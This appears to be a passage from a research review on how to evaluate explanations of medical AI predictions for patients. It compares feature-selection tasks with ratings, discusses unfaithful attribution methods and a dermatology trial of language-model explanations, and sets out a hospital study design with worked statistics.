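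Length may still have affected ratings in the pension experiment. In two of the three published pairs of examples, the empty explanation is longer than the useful one. For a couple who both had short lifespans, the useful text was a single sentence about filing early to receive more years of payments. The empty text used two sentences to say that the best ages would give the couple the most money and that several factors determined those ages. If people give credit for length, this would have raised the ratings of the empty explanations. None of these studies tested this by varying an explanation's length while keeping its information the same.

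### What people already believe

Patients often already have ideas about what causes disease when they read an explanation. If the text matches those ideas, it will probably feel clear, and they may not read it closely. If it contradicts them, they may skip the surprising part or assume they misread it. In either case, they could feel that they understood the explanation and still select the wrong features.

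Sivaprasad and colleagues believe that explanations that contradicted people's expectations were a major source of error in the hard scenarios, but they did not test this separately from the size of the trees.

One of their examples shows how a conflict could arise. They classed any HDL cholesterol reading above 1 as "high", and in their illustrative tree, high HDL can lead to a prediction of high risk. But HDL is the "good" cholesterol, and doctors usually worry when it is low. A reader who knows this might well think the rule is a mistake, while one who doesn't would probably find nothing odd, since high cholesterol is supposed to be bad. The better-informed reader could therefore be the one who leaves HDL out of their answer.

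Prior beliefs don't always override the explanations, because the local explanations moved people's answers closer to the answer key on average. Any effect of these beliefs must therefore be limited to some features or some explanations.

In the interviews about credit limits, some people also ignored explanations that didn't fit the interpretation they had settled on. One participant couldn't make sense of the contribution chart and kept using the curves for everything. But these beliefs were about how to read a chart, not about what causes a disease or a low credit score.

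Sivaprasad and colleagues already have data that could help test whether prior beliefs override the explanation, because participants ticked the features they expected to matter before they saw it. If prior beliefs do override it, participants should be more likely to omit features they hadn't ticked. A stronger test would give two groups the same tree with different labels, so that the rule for high risk mentioned high blood pressure for one group and normal blood pressure for the other.

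### "Even if" and unfamiliar terms

Finally, the wording itself may explain why ratings and correct answers differ. In Sivaprasad and colleagues' illustration, a patient, Mr Bender, is at high risk because his BMI is not healthy and he drinks more than a certain amount, "even if" he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high. The model used all four facts, so the answer key includes them all. But an ordinary reader could reasonably say that only his weight and drinking influenced the result.

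McCloy and Byrne's psychology experiment about the allergic reaction to a dessert supports this reading. An "even if" statement made people see the man's choice as less of a cause. A participant who leaves out smoking and cholesterol for Mr Bender may therefore have understood the sentence in the normal way. She would have good reason to rate it highly but would lose two marks, which would produce the gap between ratings and correct answers. This explanation also fits the many omissions of "even if" features in the heart disease experiment.

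The idea that "even if" makes people omit features is still a conjecture for health explanations, because Sivaprasad and colleagues used the phrase only in the hard scenarios and never compared it with another wording. In addition, McCloy and Byrne's participants read about an imagined alternative, whereas the "even if" clause about Mr Bender states facts. A simple experiment would give some people the original sentence and others a version such as "The model also checked his smoking and cholesterol, which did not point to high risk." If the second group omitted just as many features, "even if" would not be the cause.

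Similar names, such as cholesterol and HDL cholesterol, can account for only a small part of the omissions in the heart disease experiment. Unfamiliar terms could account for more, because a reader may skip a word she doesn't know and still feel she understood the sentence.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) studied such terms in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, using data for predicting whether a person smokes from physical measurements. They first had people rate how understandable each of the 24 features was. The average ratings ranged from 2.94 to 4.00, apparently on a five-point scale. Unexpectedly, "hearing (right)" scored fairly low, and the researchers suggest that its unit of measurement may have put people off. They also warn that people may have overestimated their understanding or been reluctant to admit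 that they didn't know a term.

They then built two models with five features each. One used the five most informative features, which included serum creatinine and "Gtp", a liver enzyme. The other used the five most understandable features from a shortlist of eight informative ones, with age and weight replacing serum creatinine and Gtp. The models were almost equally accurate. A program turned the SHAP values for each prediction into a short text.

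When 59 people rated the explanations separately, the texts with more familiar features scored only an estimated 0.08 points higher on a scale from 10 to 50. But when another 60 people saw the two texts side by side and chose the one they understood better, they picked the more familiar one in 200 of 300 choices. Differences between people may have helped to hide the effect in the separate ratings, because about 80% of the variation not explained by the type of explanation came from some participants consistently giving higher scores than others.

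This contrast suggests one way ratings could stay level while errors rise. People notice that "Gtp" is harder to understand than "weight" when they can compare the two, but the difference may not show up when they rate each one separately. We don't know whether the unfamiliar terms also led to more mistakes, because Rossberg and colleagues asked people only which explanation they felt they understood better.

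## Does picking the right features mean the explanation helped?

Feature selection has right answers, so it seems like better evidence than ratings when people rate an explanation highly but select the wrong features. Even selecting every feature correctly, though, doesn't show that the explanation helped. The person may not know what the features do, or the answer key may misdescribe the model. A patient who has correctly learned which features the model uses may also lack the information she wanted, or make a worse decision.

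### A perfect score and a harmful conclusion

Ruth's local explanation gave three reasons for her high risk of heart disease: she smokes, her blood pressure is normal and she is 65 or over. If the answer key is her path through the decision tree, she gets a perfect score by ticking smoking, blood pressure and age. But suppose her blood pressure is normal only because she takes tablets for it. She might stop taking them because the explanation listed normal blood pressure as a reason for her high risk.

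Nothing in the tree supports this. A high reading would also have put her at high risk, and for a younger smoker, normal blood pressure leads to low risk. Ruth knows that the model used her blood pressure, but she is wrong about which way it affects risk, and ticking the correct feature doesn't show that mistake.

Nor can a tick record size, interaction or cause. In the earlier model with two features, the predicted risk was 5% for a patient who didn't smoke and had normal blood pressure, 10% for smoking alone, 15% for high blood pressure alone and 40% for both. A patient with both could tick both features and still draw any of these wrong conclusions:

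| What she misunderstands | Her conclusion | The correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Size | If she didn't smoke, her predicted risk would be close to 5% | It would be 15% |
| Interaction | Lower blood pressure would help her brother, who doesn't smoke, as much as it would help her | Her predicted risk would fall by 30 points and his by 10 |
| Cause | A drug that brings her blood pressure down to normal would cut her real risk by 30 points | The model compares different patients, and the effect of a drug is a separate question |

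In the QCancer experiments, most members of the public could name the top feature but did no better than chance at saying what its percentage meant.

A patient can also correctly select every feature in an explanation of her risk score and still not know which ones to discuss with her doctor to lower her risk. *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (2026) compares two kinds of explanation for the Framingham heart risk score. One lists enough facts about the patient to justify her score. Nearly 77% of these explanations needed five or more features, with age and sex prominent among them. The other lists changes that would move her to a different risk class. Over 80% of these needed only one or two features, most often systolic blood pressure or total cholesterol.

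### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers usually take the correct answers for a feature-selection task from the explanation. A perfect score therefore shows that a user read the explanation accurately. The user can still be wrong about the model if the explanation isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect what drives the model's output.

This is not much of a worry for Ruth's tree, because a program can read the path directly from it. But attribution methods, which researchers use for more complex models, often disagree. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) use SHAP, gradients, integrated gradients and LIME to explain one patient's positive prediction from a diabetes model. The gradients method measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature, and integrated gradients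 adds up such responses between a baseline and the patient. LIME makes small changes to the patient's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs.

| Method | Features it picks out for the same prediction |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Family history of diabetes, as the most important reason for the prediction |
| SHAP | Glucose, as the most important reason for the prediction, with BMI counting against it |
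| LIME | Glucose and BMI for the prediction, insulin against it |
| Integrated gradients | Glucose and BMI for the prediction, blood pressure against it |

A participant who said that the patient's BMI made the model more likely to predict diabetes would be right under two of these answer keys but wrong under SHAP's. Rawal and colleagues point out that in real situations no source can supply the true explanation.

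SHAP and LIME agree more in some cases than in others. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, they shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, they agreed on the top three.

Disagreement between two explanation methods doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. Sarpong and Commey argue that methods often disagree because they calculate different quantities, as SHAP and Occlusion-1 do. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the data into the same features.

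Two defensible ways of ranking a model's features can give very different answers. In a diabetes model described in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026), high blood pressure ranked first of 12 features by SHAP and last by permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy the model loses when one feature's values are shuffled among the patients. Their explanation is that high blood pressure adds a lot to the prediction in combination with related features such as high cholesterol, but those features can stand in for it when its values are shuffled. A participant who leaves out high blood pressure would therefore miss the most important feature if the answer key came from SHAP, but the least important one if it came from permutation importance.

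Even the way an explanation displays a feature can affect the answer key. Designers might show age in bands, such as 65–69, to make it easier to read. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested this without changing the model. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases, but between 45% and 94% had a large change in SHAP values with no change in class. If the key includes only features above a cut-off, a large change in SHAP values could add or remove a feature.

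Which features count as correct also depends on the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models across 24 datasets. Even when two models made the same predictions, their SHAP rankings differed substantially (a rank correlation below 0.5) in 35.4% of pairs. The disagreement was mostly between models of different kinds, such as a set of decision trees and a linear equation. Each explanation could be perfectly faithful to its own model. Two hospitals could therefore give the same patient the same prediction but different reasons, and she could score full marks at both. Her scores would show that she had learned about each hospital's model, but not necessarily about her illness.

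Some explanations, however, are false. SHAP and LIME run the model on artificial patients, many of whom don't resemble real ones. A developer could build a model that uses ethnicity for realistic patients and switches to a harmless rule for the artificial ones. The explanation would then leave out ethnicity, and a patient who selected exactly the features listed would get a perfect score while wrongly believing that the model ignores ethnicity.

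Rawal and colleagues propose a test, AXE, that detected every deception of this kind in their experiments. It takes the explanation's top features, finds the real patients most similar to the patient in question on those features alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for that patient. If the top features are the right ones, the predictions should usually match. Passing the test does not prove that the explanation is faithful, because a feature that is only correlated with the one the model uses could also do well. But a researcher who runs such a check before writing the answer key has at least some evidence about the model, which adding participants to the study cannot provide.

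Unfaithful explanations can also mislead users about the AI without lowering their feature-selection scores. In the curve-prediction experiment, people were worse at predicting the AI when the highlighting was in the wrong place, but they would have got full marks on a task that asked which part was highlighted.

### The features that the model leaves out

Patients can also understand an explanation of a faithful model but find that it doesn't answer their question. The best evidence comes from the IVF study. Sivaprasad and colleagues analysed 62 feedback forms that OPIS users submitted between May 2020 and October 2024, 48 from patients and 14 from health professionals. The researchers then ran their survey of 11 people and interviewed four of them.

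They sorted the comments using an existing list of questions that people ask about AI, such as how accurate a model is, what data it learned from and why it made a prediction. They had to add a category, "Feature why not considered", for comments asking why the model left out factors such as smoking, alcohol, sperm quality and polycystic ovary syndrome. This was the most common theme apart from problems with the display. One participant wanted a more personal prediction because obesity is "quite a big factor" in whether IVF succeeds.

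These patients would probably have done well on a feature-selection task, at least for the features they asked about. They knew that OPIS did not use obesity, which is why they wondered whether to trust its prediction.

They needed to know the reason because it affects how far a patient should rely on the prediction. If a feature made little difference in the data, the prediction is probably about as accurate for a patient who has it as for anyone else. If the modellers had data on too few patients like her, the prediction could be far off. Sometimes knowing the reason isn't enough to judge this. The patient who asked about endometriosis had the most severe stage, which could have an effect even if the condition showed no significant effect across all patients who had it.

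A list of features also doesn't show how old a model is. OPIS was trained on data from treatments between 1999 and 2008. Researchers have since tested it on newer data, but a patient could select every input correctly without knowing to ask whether the model is out of date.

The study is small. Its analysis of written feedback covered 31 comments from 22 patients, and people with a complaint may be more likely to comment. The study also doesn't rule out that patients want to know how a model reasons. No survey participant raised this unprompted, but six of the 11 chose it from a list of possible questions, and eight chose the model's accuracy or its data. Patients may want information they don't think to ask for, so their unprompted questions are a good way to find what an explanation is missing but not a complete list of what it should contain.

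### A trial with moles and melanomas

A helpful explanation should improve people's decisions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 people with no medical background. After a short lesson on skin cancer, each participant judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, both with and without an AI's help. Half the pictures in the pool were melanomas, and half showed darker skin. The researchers chose each participant's pictures so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

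Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. The first group saw nothing else, the second also saw a heat map of the areas that contributed to the prediction, the third also saw similar pictures with the same label, and the fourth also read a short explanation by GPT-4V, a language model. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy rose or fell with the AI.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All pictures |
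|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the AI.

The evidence that text did this more than the bare prediction is fairly weak. The two did not differ significantly when the AI was right (p = 0.18) or when it was wrong (p = 0.11), but the gap between those two situations was significantly wider with text (p = 0.03).

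*Nature Medicine* published the trial in August 2026. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) lists the published effects of the text as +13.4 and −21.1, and the loss with the bare prediction as 14.6. These figures match the preprint. Columbia DBMI also reports the text's effects as about 13% and 21%.

The trial had no feature-selection task, but such a task could be misleading. The AI called one harmless mole a melanoma, and the accompanying text read, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A participant who then ticked "asymmetry" would have understood the explanation correctly but also picked up a plausible reason for the wrong diagnosis.

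Asymmetry might not have been the AI's reason. A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V was given only the picture and the classifier's answer and told to justify that answer. GPT-4V therefore described features it found in the picture, which may not be the ones the classifier used. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy, but they judged them against the picture, so their ratings can't show whether the explanations matched the classifier's reasons.

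People were poor judges of the text explanations. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. In the preprint, text improved accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps did when the AI was right but its explanation was low-quality, and had no such advantage when the explanation was high-quality. When the AI was wrong, people who read the text were worse than other participants at being confident only when they were correct.

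Xu and colleagues acknowledge that telling GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of may have made its text sound more confident. They collected the data in 2024, and current models might write explanations that are more accurate, or only more persuasive.

### Did the doctors resist bad advice?

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without the AI. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the language-model text raised it by 17.7. Digital Health Insights reports the same two increases for the published version and notes that the difference between them is not significant, so the trial is only weak evidence that doctors do better without the text.

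Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. It may have, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have followed bad advice without changing her score. Medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that experience helps.

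A similar problem affects the finding that the most deferential people were the least skilled. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were wrong on every picture the AI got wrong. Among the public, these people averaged 65.8% without the AI, compared with 72.5% for the others. Some of this difference comes from the definition, because less skilled people are more likely to get those pictures wrong even if they ignore the AI. The AI got two pictures wrong, so someone who ignored it and was right half the time would have a 25% chance of getting both wrong and being counted as deferential. For someone who was right 70% of the time, the chance would be 9%.

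### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions, and point out that neither agreement with the AI nor overall accuracy is enough to measure it. Both can rise simply because people follow more of the advice, as in the insulin experiment.

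In the skin trial, the public became 7.7 points more accurate overall with the text, but their agreement with the AI rose by 13.4 points when it was right and by 21.1 points when it was wrong. By this comparison, their reliance on the AI became less appropriate.

Part of the imbalance is arithmetic, though. People were right about 70% of the time without help, so they already agreed with most of the AI's right answers and had little room to improve. Suppose they were also right on 70% of the pictures that the AI got wrong. They would then have disagreed with 30% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and these are the share of disagreements in which they gave way:

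| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | 8.6 / 30 = 29% | 14.6 / 70 = 21% |
| Language-model text | 13.4 / 30 = 45% | 21.1 / 70 = 30% |

On these rough figures, people yielded to the AI's advice more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With the text, they yielded more often in both cases. The pictures the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people, but with the text, the difference between right and wrong advice remains unless people got fewer than about 38% of those pictures right without help. So participants probably weren't following the AI blindly, but they couldn't tell good advice from bad well enough to avoid the extra mistakes.

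A score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

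### How accurate must the AI be?

Whether the text is worth showing depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the bare prediction, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the two balance when:

4.8 × a = 6.5 × (1 − a)

a = 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) = 0.58

The text therefore makes people more accurate than the bare prediction does only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. An AI less accurate than that shouldn't be advising anyone, because by the same method, people do worse with the bare prediction than with no AI if the AI is right less than 63% of the time (14.6 / 23.2), and worse with the text if it is right less than 61% of the time (21.1 / 34.5). The trial's AI was right 83% of the time, and the text was better than the bare prediction by about 3 points. On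 these averages, the text is the better choice if accuracy is all that matters.

The 58% break-even accuracy is very uncertain. The confidence intervals allow a true gain of only 1 point when the AI is right and a true loss of 13 points when it is wrong, which would raise the break-even accuracy to 93%.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Nearly all of the public's improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points, compared with 0.5 for melanomas. Calling a harmless mole a melanoma usually means an unnecessary visit to the doctor, but missing a melanoma can be fatal. In the trial, accuracy rose with the text by an average of 4.8 points on ten pictures and fell by an average of 6.5 on two, for a total gain of 48 points and a total loss of 13. If losing a correct answer mattered on average more than 3.7 times as much as gaining one, showing the prediction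 alone would have been better. That depends on how many of the lost answers were missed melanomas.

Finally, an AI's average accuracy doesn't apply to every patient. Xu and colleagues found that their AI performed poorly with unusual symptoms and unexpected features in the picture. An AI that is right 83% of the time overall could easily be right less than 58% of the time for some kinds of mole. A patient with one of those moles would be better off without the persuasive text, but she can't tell this from the list of features in her explanation.

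### A cheap minimum test

There is still a good case for testing feature selection, because failing the test can show a lot even though passing it shows little. Someone who reads an explanation and doesn't select smoking probably doesn't know that smoking affected the prediction, and so can't know how much it mattered or how the prediction would change without it.

Suppose that 30% of readers understand an explanation well enough to use it. Of these, 95% tick the right features, but so do 60% of the other readers, by copying. These figures are invented. The chance that a reader who passes understands the explanation is:

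(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.40

Passing therefore raises the chance only from 30% to 40%. For a reader who fails, the same calculation gives a chance of 0.015 / 0.295, or 5%.

The test is also easy to run. The heart disease experiment needed only 50 people to reveal a large difference between two global explanations, which had not shown up in the ratings. The skin trial needed hundreds of participants and a set of pictures with reliable diagnoses. For most risk models, a trial of decisions would be harder still, because it takes years to learn whether a patient develops heart disease. It makes sense to first check whether people can pick out the right features, and to rewrite the explanation if they can't.

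Feature selection can also show that someone hasn't read the explanation, provided they couldn't have guessed the features from what they already knew. This is hard to tell from decisions alone. In the skin trial, people made better decisions largely by deferring to an AI that was usually right, which someone can do without reading the explanation.

Failure to pick the right features is informative only if the question matches the answer key. Otherwise, people who understood the explanation can still fail, as may have happened with HDL cholesterol in the heart disease experiment.

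## How should a study measure both?

Researchers have no standard design for testing explanations on users, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues think this is why they so often neglect robust evaluation. People who test medicine labels have dealt with a similar problem for years, and much of their method also applies here. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its approach for medicines sold without a prescription in *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010). The European Commission issued a readability guideline in 2009 for the leaflets inside medicine packs, and the Kosovo Medicines Agency (2025) publishes a copy.

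Suppose a hospital plans to show patients predictions from Ruth's heart disease tree. The hospital has written a new global explanation of the tree and wants to know whether it helps patients.

### Deciding what "help" means

The hospital should first list what patients need to be able to do after reading the explanation. The FDA calls these communication objectives. It recommends treating those with the greatest clinical consequences as primary and setting a target for each before the study starts.

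For Ruth, the most dangerous misreading is that normal blood pressure raises her risk, because she might then stop taking her tablets. Avoiding that mistake should be a primary objective. Knowing that the tree also uses cholesterol matters less because it doesn't affect what she does next.

If the hospital wants more smokers to quit, a comprehension test won't show whether it has succeeded. The FDA warns that label comprehension studies don't predict how people will use a medicine, which is measured in separate "actual use" studies. It recommends testing comprehension first, and the same order makes sense for AI explanations.

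### Pairing each rating with a task

A rating and a task can disagree simply because they are about different things. To prevent this, the hospital can write them in pairs, with each pair covering one ability:

| Rating statement | Matching task | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I could tell which facts the model uses" | Tick every fact that the model uses for any patient | Smoking, blood pressure, age, diabetes, cholesterol |
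| "I could tell how the model would treat another patient" | What is the result for a non-smoker of 70 with diabetes and normal cholesterol? | Low risk |
| "I could tell what would change this patient's result" | Would Ruth still be at high risk in the model if she didn't smoke? | No |
| "I could tell what the model leaves out" | Did the model take account of her father's heart attack at 45? | No |

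None of these statements mentions an explanation, so people who see only a prediction can rate them too. Each ability needs several questions, because someone who guesses will get a single yes-or-no question right half the time. Participants should rate the statements before they do the tasks. Otherwise their ratings will partly reflect how the test went, and patients at home don't take a test.

Participants should be able to look back at the explanation while they answer, as they could at home. The FDA allows this in tests of drug labels. Looking back makes copying easier, so the questions have to require more than matching words. The EU guideline recommends wording questions differently from the leaflet, asking them in a different order from the text, and having people answer in their own words.

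FDA also recommends including "I don't know" as an answer option, so that people don't have to guess. An AI study should offer this separately from "can't tell from this explanation", which is sometimes the right answer. FDA advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as an option when it is the correct answer, because people who don't know the answer will choose it because it sounds responsible. An open question, such as "What should Ruth do about this result?", avoids this problem.

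The hospital should fix and publicly register the answer key and scoring formula before it collects any data, as Baer and colleagues did with their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis. For open questions, the plan should state how to classify the answers. When two of the researchers independently classified participants' descriptions of the AI's pattern, they agreed on 173 of 200 and settled the other 27 by discussion. The hospital can check the key by giving a few colleagues the questions and a diagram of the tree. If they understand the tree but disagree with the key, the question probably needs rewriting.

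### Four groups

The hospital should randomly assign each participant to see one of the following with every patient's prediction:

- nothing else
- an empty explanation, such as "The model compared this patient's details with patterns from many earlier patients and found that high risk was the best match"
- the local explanation
- the new global explanation.

The prediction-only group shows what people can work out without an explanation. Most will tick smoking anyway, so the hospital needs to compare any high score with this group's. Baer and colleagues had no such group, so when people shown 70% correct highlighting did little better than guessing, the researchers couldn't tell whether the highlighting had been useless or had drawn attention to the wrong place.

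The empty explanation tests whether the content matters. It should be about as long as the real explanations and look like them. If people rate it as highly as the global explanation, a high rating for the global explanation is not evidence that its content helped.

If every participant sees all four versions, anyone who has read the global explanation knows the rules of the tree and can use them on the versions that follow. Assigning a separate group to each version avoids this but requires more participants.

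Every participant should also answer a few questions before seeing any explanation, to measure what they already believe. The later questions should be about different patients, so that nobody can repeat an answer from memory. Rago and colleagues prepared two sets of low-risk patients and two sets of high-risk patients with similar risk profiles, to avoid repeating patients and to control for order. The hospital could use one set before the explanation and the other after, and swap them for half the participants. The patients within each set should appear in random order.

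### When the AI is wrong

The study should include some wrong predictions, and the hospital should score these cases separately. But it is unfair to expect a lay user to spot an error that nothing on the page reveals. For example, if a healthy 45-year-old with a low-risk prediction has a heart attack, she could not have foreseen it from any explanation of the tree.

A fairer case gives the participant a reason for doubt. For example, a patient's description might say that he quit smoking 20 years ago, while the hospital's record still lists him as a smoker. An explanation that cites smoking lets the participant notice the mistake, and the right response is to have the record corrected. Another patient might have a serious condition that the model doesn't account for. Other cases should contain no such problem, because otherwise someone who objects to every prediction would get full marks.

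Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately. In their experiment the AI was always right, so a correct explanation accurately described both the AI and the task. In practice, an explanation can accurately describe a bad reason for a prediction. A study must include such cases to show whether lay users recognise bad reasons.

### Confidence in each answer

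The hospital should ask for a confidence level with each answer, because a single rating can't show whether someone knows which of her answers are wrong. For questions with two options, the scale can run from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). A person is well calibrated if she is right on about 70% of the answers she gives with 70% confidence, and likewise at other levels.

Suppose Tom answers ten questions. He is 90% confident in five of them and gets three right. He is 60% confident in the other five and also gets three right. His average confidence is 75%, but he is right only 60% of the time, so he is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

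This average can hide errors that cancel out. The Brier score avoids the problem by averaging the squared gap between each confidence level and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

Tom's score is 0.285. A perfect score is 0, and giving 50% confidence for every answer would score 0.25, so Tom's confidence ratings are less informative than if he had said he was guessing each time. Most of his score comes from the two answers he got wrong with 90% confidence. Errors like these are dangerous for a patient because she sees no reason to check them.

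### Whom to recruit

Participants should be people who might receive the prediction. For heart disease, that means adults at risk, many of them over 60. Most people in the heart disease experiment were under 30. Baer and colleagues recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree. That was reasonable for a study of abstract curves, but the same restriction would make a hospital's explanation look clearer than it is.

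The FDA wants label studies to include people with low literacy in proportion to their share of the population, and enough of them to analyse separately. It considers education a poor substitute for a literacy test. It suggests several tests, and recommends considering the Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults if people have to interpret numbers on the label. A study of risk predictions should also measure numeracy, because its participants have to interpret numbers too.

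The EU guideline suggests looking for participants in places such as community centres and patient support groups, and including people who don't use written documents at work. It excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists. It also recommends limiting each session to 45 minutes.

In an online questionnaire, weak readers may understand the explanation but not the question. A trained interviewer can read the questions aloud, but the FDA warns that interviewers may lead people towards an answer and should follow a script. The hospital could interview the participants with low literacy and let the others answer online, as long as it does this the same way in all four groups.

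### Could a language model take the test instead?

Researchers can ask a language model to play a 70-year-old patient with little schooling, and repeat this for hundreds of invented patients. The whole study might take an afternoon. This could be useful as a trial run before recruiting anyone. If the model gives a defensible answer that isn't in the answer key, the question is probably ambiguous.

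Simulated patients are much less suitable for the study itself. A language model can define HDL cholesterol and doesn't get bored by the third rule, so it may have no trouble with passages that people misread. Researchers can prompt it to make mistakes, but they may not be the ones patients make. A large simulated sample can also look misleadingly precise. Four hundred answers from one model show how that model responds, and generating 4,000 would not make them more representative of patients.

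To find out whether simulated patients make the same mistakes as real patients, the hospital would have to give both groups the same test. If their mistakes matched for several explanations, the hospital could have some confidence in using the simulation to compare further drafts. Matching average scores would not be enough, because two groups can have the same average but get completely different questions wrong.

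Readability formulas, an older way to check a text without asking anyone, have a similar role. *Making leaflets clearer* describes them as a rough measure that is sometimes useful, but less rigorous than the face-to-face tests that Europe requires for medicine leaflets.

### Analysing the answers

If 50 people answer 20 questions each, the hospital has 1,000 answers, but they are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Someone who has understood the tree will get most of her questions right. The usual adjustment is:

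effective number of answers = all answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of questions per person, and ρ is the correlation between two answers by the same person. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 345 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation would produce far too many significant differences.

A mixed model solves the problem by estimating each participant's ability and each question's difficulty along with the effect of the explanation. One group then doesn't appear to do better just because a few of its members are very good at the task. The model can also include each participant's score from before the explanation. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the number of participants the study needs by about a quarter.

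Ratings need a different model because their levels may not be equally far apart. An ordinal model uses only the order of the levels. It estimates how much an explanation changes the odds of a rating above any given level. For example, an odds ratio of 2 means that the explanation doubles both the odds of choosing "agree" or higher and the odds of choosing "strongly agree".

The hospital should also calculate the correlation between ratings and scores separately in each group.

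### Showing that a difference is small

Suppose the hospital wants to replace the global explanation with a shorter one. A non-inferiority test can provide evidence that people don't do much worse with the shorter text, which a non-significant difference doesn't show. The researchers choose the largest drop they would accept, called the margin, and test whether they can rule out a drop of that size. An equivalence test checks whether they can rule out a difference that large in either direction, so it suits a claim that two explanations have similar ratings.

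Baer and colleagues planned their curve-prediction experiment this way. They needed to know how much people's accuracy would vary, and had no data yet. They assumed that accuracy was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.35 and 0.95, which gives a standard deviation of:

0.60 / √12 = 0.173

With 50 people in each group and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, the smallest drop that the study had an 80% chance of detecting was:

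(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.173 × √(2/50) = 0.086

If there was really no drop in accuracy, the study had an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 8.6 percentage points. In that calculation, 1.645 comes from the significance threshold and 0.842 from the 80% chance. The researchers set the margin at 0.10, or two extra errors in 20 curves, and had an 89% chance of ruling out a drop that large if there was really none.

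They ran both tests on each comparison, which gives four possible verdicts:

| Did the first test detect a drop? | Did the second rule out a drop of 10 points? | Verdict | Comparisons with this verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Meaningful reduction | 100% to 70% correct, 100% to 55%, 85% to 70% |
| Yes | Yes | Small but detectable | None |
| No | Yes | No meaningful difference | 70% to 55% |
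| No | No | Inconclusive | 100% to 85% |

The last row is the most useful. From the first test alone, a careless reader could have concluded that explanations which are 85% correct are as good as perfect ones. The second test shows that the experiment didn't settle whether they are.

The first verdict, "meaningful reduction", means only that a drop is probably real and might be as large as the 10-point margin. Between 85% and 70% correctness, accuracy fell by an estimated 8.1 points, which is less than the margin. The largest drop, between 100% and 55% correctness, has a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 24 points, so it could also be slightly smaller than the margin.

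The finding of "no meaningful difference" also calls for caution. At 70% correctness, people were right 54.4% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy could fall only about four points before reaching chance, so a drop of 10 was hardly possible. A non-inferiority test is informative only if the explanation in the comparison works, which is another reason to include a prediction-only group.

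The margin should depend on how much the explanation helps. People with fully correct highlighting were 19 points above guessing, so a version that lost 10 points would have lost more than half of the benefit. The hospital could instead require a shorter explanation to keep at least two thirds of the global explanation's advantage over the prediction alone.

### How many people?

Accuracy in the experiment varied more than expected. With fully correct explanations, the standard deviation was 0.237, because some people learned the pattern and others never did. For the comparison between 100% and 85% correctness, the smallest drop in accuracy that the study had an 80% chance of detecting was about 10 points, rather than the planned 8.6. An 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point drop would have required around 74 people per group.

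The hospital should expect a similar split between people who grasp the rules and people who don't. With a standard deviation of 0.24 and a margin of 10 points, the number it needs in each group for a 90% chance of ruling out such a drop, if there is none, is:

2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.24² / 0.10² = 99

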